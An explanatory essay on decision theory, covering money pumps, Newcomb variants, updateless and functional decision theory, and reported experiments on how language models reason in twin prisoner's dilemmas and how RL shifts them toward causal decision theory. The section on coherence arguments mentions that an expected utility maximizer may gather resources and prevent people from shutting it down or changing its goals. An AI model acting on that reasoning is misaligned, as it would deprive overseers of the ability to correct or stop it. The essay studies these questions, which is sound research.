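Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. If it says you will win, you would gain $1 by betting on the Yankees or $2 by betting on the Red Sox. If it says you will lose, you would lose $2 by betting on the Yankees or $1 by betting on the Red Sox. EDT therefore recommends betting on the Red Sox either way, which loses an average of $0.70 per game (0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2). CDT recommends betting on the Yankees, which gains an average of $0.70.

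CDT's advice here depends on your having had no strong expectation about which bet you would make. If you thought each bet was equally likely, the Yankees would still have a 90% chance after either announcement. But if you were sure you would bet on the Yankees, hearing that you will lose would convince you that the Red Sox are going to win.

Ahmed answers that only what you can foresee from your evidence at the time should count. Once you know that you will win, the Red Sox bet has the better foreseeable return. The blog post objects that this standard amounts to assuming EDT. Its author also admits having no neutral reason to compare people with the same box contents, and concludes that such arguments always beg the question.

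Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains the disagreement as one about what we are testing. If an experiment varies only the act and controls for everything the act doesn't cause, taking both boxes always earns an extra $1,000. If we instead assign people a decision theory before the predictor examines them, those whose theory recommends taking one box do better. Both experiments measure ordinary causal effects. Greene prefers the second but doesn't think it vindicates EDT. If both boxes are transparent, EDT recommends taking both, so its followers usually find that the predictor has left out the larger prize.

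### Exploiting people who obey the axioms

Money pumps, which exploit people with cyclic preferences, are supposed to give a more practical reason to obey the axioms than statistics about imaginary populations. Arntzenius describes a similar problem for preferences that change over time. In his example, you have ordered orange juice for the day after tomorrow and would pay 10 cents to switch to coffee, but you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to switch back. He acknowledges that a person who foresees this might wisely refuse the first switch, but he still finds the preferences deeply worrying.

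This is a reason to obey the axioms only if obeying them offers some protection. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who can make money from someone who obeys the axioms. Two closed boxes cost $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy. You and she agree that her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and you cannot choose at random.

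| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A follower of CDT gives the three predictions fixed probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₀, which add up to 1. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to contain money. The causal expected value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends a purchase. But whichever box you buy has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so people who buy lose an average of $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25, and EDT therefore recommends keeping your money.

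The buyer hasn't broken any of Savage's axioms on this table. With p₁ = p₂ = 1/2, for example, the ordinary formula gives each box a value of $0.50, and the buyer can rank all the imaginary acts using the same probabilities. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, refusing box 1 makes sense only if p₁ is above 2/3, and refusing box 2 only if p₂ is above 2/3. The two probabilities can't both be that high, so following the axioms on this table means buying a box, and an evidentialist has to break them to avoid losing money.

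As in Newcomb's problem, this reverses in a table whose states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". The evidentialist can then obey the axioms with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, while the buyer's choice fits them only if "right" has a probability below 2/3. The buyer doesn't violate Jeffrey's axioms either, because a causal decision theorist can agree that "I buy a box" is bad news and buy one anyway.

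### Bad luck or bad judgement

Since the buyer has broken no axiom, one might blame the environment, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that some environments are unfair, since for any decision theory one can imagine a problem that rewards people for following a different one. But this defence is less convincing for their buyer, who could have declined to buy and lost nothing, whereas most two-boxers never had a chance of getting the million.

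The reply that worked for two-boxers also fails for buyers by its own standard. Given what is in the boxes, a two-boxer always does better than they would have by taking one box, but a buyer usually does worse than they would have by refusing. Suppose the seller predicted box 1, so the money is in box 2. If buyers are equally likely to choose either box, 75% of those in this situation buy box 1 and lose $1, and 25% buy box 2 and gain $2. They lose an average of $0.25, while anyone who refuses loses nothing. So buyers do worse on average than refusers even if we compare only people whose boxes had the same contents, as causal decision theorists recommend.

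A causal decision theorist can still say, correctly, that the purchase was reasonable given the buyer's probabilities before choosing. But the buyer also knew that these probabilities would change for the worse as soon as they chose. This looks like a real failing in how the buyer decides, although it doesn't violate the axioms.

### A sure loss in two steps

Opponents of EDT might not be persuaded by a loss that is only "expected", because the two theories calculate expectations differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that leads to a certain loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. You know all of this in advance, but on Monday you cannot commit to what you will do on Tuesday.

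On Monday, a follower of CDT knows that they will buy a box on Tuesday. They can't yet choose which, so they predict their purchase as they would anybody else's, and expect to lose $0.25. So they prefer to pay $0.20 to cancel the offer, even though they could have had $0 for certain by not cancelling and then buying neither box. Anyone who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would make the same decision on Monday, even if they followed EDT until then.

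The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that somebody else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to the seller closed.

This person also obeys the axioms on each day. On Monday they prefer losing $0.20 to an expected loss of $0.25, and on Tuesday they would prefer an expected gain of $0.50 to nothing. Their evaluations conflict across the two days, because on Monday they think facing Tuesday's choice will make them worse off, while on Tuesday they would be glad to have it, although they have learned nothing in between. A representation theorem describes one ranking at one time, so it cannot rule out this conflict. To call the two choices incoherent, we need a further principle about how a person's evaluations at different times should be related.

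### How causal decision theorists can respond

The seller needs very little accuracy to profit, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a causal decision theorist well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least $0.05 but loses $0.055 on average. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller could also predict a deterministic computer program perfectly if she had its source code.

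Tossing a coin helps if the seller can't foresee how it will land. The chosen box then contains money half the time, so the buyer gains $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to picking the better box. The seller can also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing then loses money, so a follower of CDT picks a box without a coin and is exploited as before. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help either, because no option is ratifiable. If the buyer decided on one box, the other would look better, and if the buyer decided on neither, both would probably contain money, so buying would look better.

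Another proposal is to evaluate whole policies. On Monday, "refuse everything" is certain to be $0.20 better than "pay to cancel", so someone choosing a policy would not pay. But they could still choose a policy of buying a box, since the seller has already made her prediction, and they would then lose $0.25 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find it hard to say how far back such a policy should reach. If it includes a trivial choice made before the predictor examined you, such as whether to eat a peppermint, adding that choice to Newcomb's problem would turn a two-boxer into a one-boxer.

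Their most promising modification drops the assumption that the buyer has a single probability function. Suppose the buyer's beliefs include one function on which box 1 is 75% likely to be empty and another on which box 2 is, and the buyer judges each option by the function that makes it look worst. Each box is then worth −$0.25, so the buyer refuses both. In Newcomb's problem the buyer still takes both boxes, because that is $1,000 better than taking one on every function. No single probability function fits the two refusals, so this version of CDT avoids the loss only by violating Savage's axioms, and the threat of exploitation is here a reason to break them.

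### The same arguments against evidential decision theory

Arntzenius argues that EDT has its own problem with time. Suppose box A contains $10 or nothing, box B contains $1, and Mary may take A alone or both. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, EDT values taking A alone at $9 and taking both at $2. Mary types her choice into a computer and then sees what is in the boxes before anyone opens them. By then she no longer remembers exactly what she typed. If she sees $10 in A, she will value having taken both at $11 and having taken A alone at $10. If she sees that A is empty, she will value them at $1 and $0. Either way, she will wish that she had taken both, and she knows this before she chooses.

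He proposes that a person's present desire for something should equal the average of the desires they expect to have later, at least when the only change is that they learn more. He proves that CDT meets this requirement if the causal situations are specific enough, whereas Mary's values under EDT don't. If she thinks A is equally likely to turn out full or empty, her later values average $5 for A and $6 for both.

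An evidentialist can object to the way Arntzenius takes the average. He weights each thing Mary might see by her overall probability of seeing it. If we instead use the probabilities given that she takes A, the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = $9, which equals her present value. The blog post *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that a version of the principle stated with conditional desirability follows from the corresponding principle for belief. So whether EDT violates such a requirement depends on whether the weights should vary with the act, which is the original dispute.

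Satisfying Arntzenius's principle doesn't protect a CDT buyer from the seller. The causal value of buying box 1 on Tuesday is the same whether the buyer calculates it on Monday or on Tuesday. The trouble arises because the buyer predicts the purchase as an event on Monday but evaluates it as an act on Tuesday, and the principle doesn't cover that change.

We can also construct a sure loss for EDT from the baseball bets. Before the predictor speaks, a follower of EDT agrees that the Yankees are the better bet, with an expected gain of $0.70. They also know that after the announcement they will bet on the Red Sox and lose $0.70 on average. So they should be willing to pay $1 for the predictor to stay silent, and then bet on the Yankees. Whoever wins, they end up exactly $1 worse off than if they had listened for free and bet on the Yankees.

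Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", and paying for silence fits that description. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the complaint but disagree with his using Newcomb's problem to support it, because some rival theories also recommend taking only one box in that problem.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that EDT is inconsistent over time in cases like these, but they think CDT's inconsistency is worse. An evidentialist changes their mind because they have received information, and their act is no longer evidence about what they now know. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. This makes the evidentialist's change of mind easier to understand, but they still lose the dollar. In both cases, a person pays to restrict their own later choice, even though their preferences at each moment can obey the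 axioms of their preferred theory. They would have been better off for certain if they had not paid and had chosen differently later.

So neither loss shows that the person has broken an axiom of a representation theorem. Both people lack a way to choose today according to the plan that looked best yesterday. Greene's success-first theories are meant to provide something like this, and they recommend taking one box whether or not the boxes are transparent. People who follow such a theory tend to find the million, but if the predictor has made a mistake, they get nothing and leave behind $1,000 they can see.

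## What this means for coherence arguments about advanced AI

Some researchers use results like Savage's to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Their coherence argument is that an agent who violates the expected utility axioms will sometimes make choices that are worse by its own standards. They conclude that sufficiently capable systems will stop making such choices and will therefore look to us like expected utility maximizers.

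The prediction matters because an expected utility maximizer, whatever its goals, may have reason to gather resources and to prevent people from shutting it down or changing those goals. Grace (2021) defends this line of thought against Rohin Shah and others in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. By "goal-directed" Grace means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

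### Choices that are worse by the agent's own lights

Eliezer Yudkowsky sets out the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He calls a strategy dominated if some other available strategy does strictly better. In one example, a hospital administrator has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. If no reallocation would save more lives, we can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life, even if he has never thought of one.

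In another example, someone with Allais's preferences can lose two cents for nothing. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose you have these preferences, and a coin toss decides whether you get nothing or whichever of the first two options a switch selects. The switch is set to the certain million. Before the toss, you pay a penny to move it, because that gives you a 45% chance of $5 million instead of a 50% chance of $1 million. If you win the toss, you pay another penny to move it back. You then have the same million you would have had if you had left the switch alone, minus two cents.

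Yudkowsky uses these examples to illustrate why a theorem ought to exist. He cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as an actual theorem. Roughly, any rule for acting on observations either agrees with Bayesian updating from some prior or is dominated by a rule that does. He accepts that perfect coherence is usually too hard to compute. But if a machine is much more intelligent than we are, we may be unable to spot its remaining mistakes, and it will still look coherent to us.

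### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem shows that agents who can't be represented as expected utility maximizers are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker are about which preferences fit an expected utility formula, not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led into a sure loss, but they don't constrain preferences. Wald's theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

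Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose you don't prefer a Fabergé egg to your long-lost wedding album, or the album to the egg. If you were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it to the album. If you still prefer neither after the dollar is added, your preferences are incomplete, and no utility function can represent them. The album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, but you prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

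A gap can cost you money. You might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. But your preferences didn't require either swap, and Thornley describes a policy that prevents the loss, which is to never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, you would keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. He argues that if you know which offers are coming, the policy never makes you act against your preferences.

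Thornley's critics have made several replies:

- Few people ever claimed that advanced AI must satisfy every axiom, since a powerful system could violate one in a situation that never comes up. Thornley answers that he is also denying the weaker claim, that such a system would be liable to a loss if the situation did come up.
- Real agents don't know which offers are coming. An agent who treated the egg and the album as equally good would avoid the loss without having to know.
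- An agent who remembers its past choices and sticks to them will gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete.
- The policy can give bad advice when chance is involved. Suppose you turn down a sure $5 for a lottery ticket, the ticket loses, and someone then offers you $4. Both the $4 and going home with nothing are worse than the $5, so the policy forbids both.

Thornley could avoid the last problem by applying the policy to whole plans instead of single outcomes. The reply about memory is good if we only care about behaviour, but then an agent's final preferences depend on the order in which it met its options. Thornley seems right about what the theorems prove. His critics may still be right that capable systems will tend to lose their preference gaps, but that is a forecast about how people will build and train these systems.

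### Agents inside the world they act on

In cases like Newcomb's problem, the argument's prediction would not follow from complete preferences alone. AI systems are more likely than people to face such cases, because a developer can run many copies of a system, test it in a simulation, or read its code to predict what it will do. The system's choice is then evidence about what its copies choose and what the developer has predicted.

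*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to what appears on the screen. Emmy is a robot who is part of the environment she acts on, so her choice is itself a fact about that environment. The environment may also contain another robot with the same source code and experiences, and it is unclear whether Emmy should choose as though she controlled both.

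Such an agent may even have trouble with choices that don't involve copies. In Demski and Garrabrant's "five-and-ten problem", a program with access to its own code can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds one in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

If the program searches for proofs for long enough, it takes the $5 instead of the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the program found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The second half would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The program can itself prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement with this property is provable. The program therefore finds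 the proof and takes the $5.

This difficulty does not arise in Savage's theorem because the theorem starts with a table of what each act would lead to. Emmy has to construct the table herself, and she may already know which act she will choose.

### What "dominated" means when choices are correlated

The coherence argument assumes that capable agents avoid dominated strategies, but whether a strategy is dominated depends on what we hold fixed when comparing it with the alternatives. In Newcomb's problem, if we hold the contents of the opaque box fixed, one-boxing is $1,000 worse in every state, and the argument implies that all capable systems will take both boxes. If we instead hold fixed whether the predictor makes a mistake, neither choice dominates.

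Wald's theorem does not settle the matter, because it compares what different rules achieve in the same circumstances, and we first have to say which circumstances stay the same when the rule changes. Yudkowsky can't intend the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem to be among them, because he and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT), which recommends taking one box. His essay's reading list also refers to "the controversial counterfactual at the heart of the expected utility formula".

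The argument's conclusion is ambiguous too, because "looks like an expected utility maximizer" could describe a follower of EDT or of CDT. The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how much this matters. Two copies of a system each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* uses these payoffs, with the system's own points first:

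| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a system cares only about its own points and thinks there is a 90% chance that its copy will make the same choice. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Under CDT, the probability p that the copy cooperates is the same whichever choice the system makes. Cooperating is worth 2p − 1 and defecting 2p, so defecting is one point better for every p.

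Both systems can have complete and transitive preferences, the same utilities and the same estimate of how reliable the correlation is, yet make opposite choices when each picks the option it ranks highest. Knowing that an AI system is coherent and what its utilities are is therefore not enough to predict whether it will cooperate with its copies.

The reverse inference is also unsafe. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a designer can get CDT agents to cooperate by making them care about each other. If each system values its copy's points as much as its own, cooperating scores 2 and defecting scores 1 when the copy cooperates, and cooperating scores 1 and defecting scores 0 when the copy defects. Someone who sees only cooperation can't tell whether the system is selfish and follows EDT or is generous and follows CDT.

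### Choosing policies instead of acts

One response is to have the agent choose between policies, which are rules that fix what it does in every situation it may meet. Suppose the agent adopts a policy before the predictor examines it, and the predictor misreads 10% of policies of either kind. We can then use "the predictor reads the policy correctly" and "the predictor misreads it" as the states. The one-boxing policy is worth $900,000 and the two-boxing policy $101,000, as in the table with "right" and "wrong" as states. Causal decision theorists can no longer object that the choice influences whether the forecast is correct, because a policy adopted in advance influences the forecast itself and leaves the chance of an error at 10%. Acts and states are now independent in both senses, so Savage's formula, EDT and CDT all favour the one-boxing policy.

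Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, agents should keep choosing in this way even after the predictor has acted. They should do whatever their earlier self would have thought wisest. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the theory's appeal with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents.

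How Bob interprets a hidden card depends on Alice's policy, though the card does not. So she can keep her card secret only if she would also hide it when revealing it would help her.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The difference between choosing acts and choosing policies is clearest when both boxes are transparent. In the version described by *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that you would take one box on seeing it. Suppose it is right 90% of the time. There are four policies:

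| If you see the million | If you see an empty box | Predictor right | Predictor wrong | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $0 | $1,001,000 | $100,100 |

UDT recommends the first policy. EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes whatever you see, because once you can see the money, your choice is no longer evidence about it.

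The best policy depends on which situation the predictor considers. Suppose it puts the million in the other box if and only if it predicts that you would leave the $1,000 on seeing that box empty. The best policy is to leave the $1,000 if the other box is empty and take both boxes if it is full. This has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,001,000 = $900,900, although people who follow it and see an empty box get nothing.

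Demski has since defended judging decision theories by such comparisons. He treats a decision problem as a setting where we can insert different decision procedures and see how well they do. The comparison is fair to a procedure only if the problem is "calibrated" for it, meaning roughly that the probabilities we give the agent match what happens when we insert that procedure.

Fisher's smoking case fails this test for CDT. CDT agents smoke whether or not they have the gene, so if they know this about themselves, they can't believe that their smoking is a sign of the gene. Transparent Newcomb passes the test because we can insert any procedure, and the predictor can work out what that procedure would do on seeing the million and fill the box accordingly.

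This last step matters because the predictor may ask about an observation that the agent never makes. Demski also considers a stricter version of calibration, which requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate inside the predictor's hypothetical too. An agent who seems to see a million must then allow that the agent itself may exist only in that hypothetical. It could have an ordinary reason to take one box, since its choice might determine whether the real box gets filled.

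### The cost of a prior, and a different question

UDT needs a prior, the probabilities the agent started with. To follow the first policy in the table, you have to keep weighing the possibilities at 0.9 and 0.1 even when you are looking at the million. EDT needs only your present beliefs, and CDT needs those plus causal information. Demski considers the need for a prior a real drawback of UDT, because it is hard to say what the prior should contain, such as which mathematical truths. He and Garrabrant add that an earlier self can settle everything in advance only if it can foresee every situation. An agent smaller than its environment will have to think of new possibilities as it goes along.

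Some decision theorists reply that which policy is best to have and which act is right are separate questions. You can agree that one-boxing is the best policy to have and still think that someone who sees two full boxes should take both. Demski rejects this division. He argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not set one of its decisions against another.

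This is a good argument for building agents that choose policies, but it doesn't show that an agent who takes both boxes has incoherent preferences. If someone sees the million and wants to leave with as much money as possible, taking both boxes serves that goal.

As in the dispute over which theory's followers get rich, the verdict also depends on what we compare. Schwarz notes that an engineer designing an agent for a lifetime of problems might get better results from FDT, which also recommends one-boxing here. But if someone punished agents for following FDT, the engineer would be wise to build a different kind of agent.

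Schwarz also doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem can be adapted to functional decision theory (FDT). If he is right, FDT needs a different theorem. FDT evaluates an act by supposing that FDT recommends it. But FDT is a mathematical function with a fixed output, so all but one of these suppositions are mathematically impossible, and probabilities under an impossible supposition may not be coherent. Joyce's theorem also requires that when you suppose C, you are certain of C. FDT can violate this requirement. For example, it tells you to refuse a blackmailer because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. On the supposition that FDT recommends refusing, you will probably never receive a threat, so you can't be certain that you will refuse one.

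### When the predictor reads the code

Evaluating policies restores independence only if the predictor responds to behaviour alone. Two programs can follow the same policy in different ways. One might calculate expected utilities before choosing, while the other has an instruction to take one box. Suppose a predictor reads the code and gives $1,000,000 only to programs that don't calculate. The same policy then yields the money in one program and nothing in the other, so the policy and the predictor's accuracy no longer determine the payoff. Demski's definition of a decision problem excludes such cases because it allows the problem to query a procedure any number of times but not to read its source code.

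We could instead treat whole programs as the options, but the predictor may find some programs harder to read than others. If it misreads 10% of one-boxing programs and 40% of two-boxing programs, the probability of an error again depends on the option. Savage's formula then needs new states that specify how the predictor would read each program. With these states, the two-boxing program is worth 0.4 × 1,001,000 + 0.6 × 1,000 = $401,000, so one-boxing is still better here.

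A harder case arises when an AI system chooses its successor's program after someone has predicted its choice. That choice is then correlated with a settled fact, and EDT and CDT can disagree about which program to choose, just as they do about the boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### How language models reason about these problems

Researchers have begun to measure how language models handle such cases. DTBench, a benchmark created at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Caspar Oesterheld. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 have objectively correct answers, for example questions about what a given theory recommends. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, for example whether it would take one box.

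More capable models tend to favour EDT's answers over CDT's. Researchers who worked on the benchmark reported a correlation of about 0.8 between a model's score on the first kind of question and its preference for EDT's answers on the second. The correlation was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. The researchers don't know the cause. Better reasoning might lead models to EDT, but developers may also have trained newer models on more text by people who favour one-boxing.

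A high score for EDT on the attitude questions may reflect sympathy for FDT or UDT, because all three theories give the same answer to most of them. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked directly. Emery Cooper also notes that some questions measure other things. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that her new agent will behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 said no four times out of four, which counts as the CDT answer but may only show what the model thinks assistants are obliged to mention. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that all the major models take one box, but this is based on informal questioning that its author describes as an exploration.

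Choices in a game are better evidence of behaviour than stated attitudes. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten choices at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a similarity score, the results were:

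| Models | Behaviour as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0% and always cooperate by somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80% similarity (70% of the time), then returns to defecting |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

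Ten choices per level is a small sample, but the difference between always cooperating and always defecting is too large to be noise. The models' written reasoning suggests that they weren't cooperating out of altruism. Kundu and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning for 17 possible justifications. The player's own payoff was important in every model's reasoning, while the players' combined welfare rarely came up. As similarity rose, up to 96% of the reasoning appealed to the idea that similar reasoners will make the same choice. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT does.

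Models that used the score as a probability also had to assume something about what the other player would do if it didn't match them. Most assumed that it would defect. With the payoffs in the earlier table, cooperating is then worth 2r − 1 at similarity r and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better above 50%. A few assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did, which makes cooperating better only above 75%. So two models that both reason like EDT can disagree about whether to cooperate at a similarity of 60%.

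The models were also bad at judging whether the score was informative. Kundu and colleagues told five of them which test the score came from, but this made little difference to how much they cooperated. Two of the tests consisted of random coin tosses and die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that a score based on these was noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Treating noise as evidence is a mistake, but it doesn't violate the expected utility axioms, which allow an agent to believe that coin tosses reveal how another player thinks.

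### What training favours

The coherence argument assumes that some process will remove bad strategies from capable systems. In current systems, reinforcement learning would do part of this by making a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Which strategies it removes depends on how the training compares one choice with another.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tests this with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The training used 32 descriptions of prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of oneself, such as two market stalls deciding whether to cut their prices. The model answered each description 16 times. Each answer's score was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, and training reinforced answers that scored above the group's average.

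Suppose eight of the answers cooperate and eight defect. An answer that cooperates faces seven cooperators and eight defectors, so its grade is (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. An answer that defects faces eight cooperators and seven defectors, so its grade is 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection whenever the group is divided. But once all the copies defect, each earns 0, whereas each would have earned 1 if they had all cooperated.

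The effect spread beyond the game. After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked directly. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from EDT's to CDT's and two switched the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with none of 20 before training. The experimenters chose a simple, inexpensive set-up to show the effect, and think it very unlikely that developers would train commercial models directly on such games. Other training with several interacting agents could have a similar, though perhaps much weaker, effect.

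A more general result applies to value-based reinforcement learning, in which a system estimates how much reward each action brings and favours the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell et al., 2021) proves that such a system can converge only to a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, this rules out one-boxing if the predictor responds to the system's policy rather than to its individual choices.

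To see why, suppose the system takes one box with probability x, and the predictor knows x but can't foresee individual choices. It fills the opaque box with probability x. When x is 0.9, the system receives an average of $900,000 after taking one box and $901,000 after taking both, so it learns to take both more often. As x falls, both averages fall, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead, until the system always takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If the predictor could foresee each choice with 90% accuracy, the averages would be $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, and the same system would learn to take one box.

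Occasional random exploration, a common way for such systems to try out actions they don't currently favour, doesn't solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may fail to foresee a single random theft, or may see no point in punishing it, so the applicant learns from exploring that stealing pays. But if it adopted stealing as its policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.
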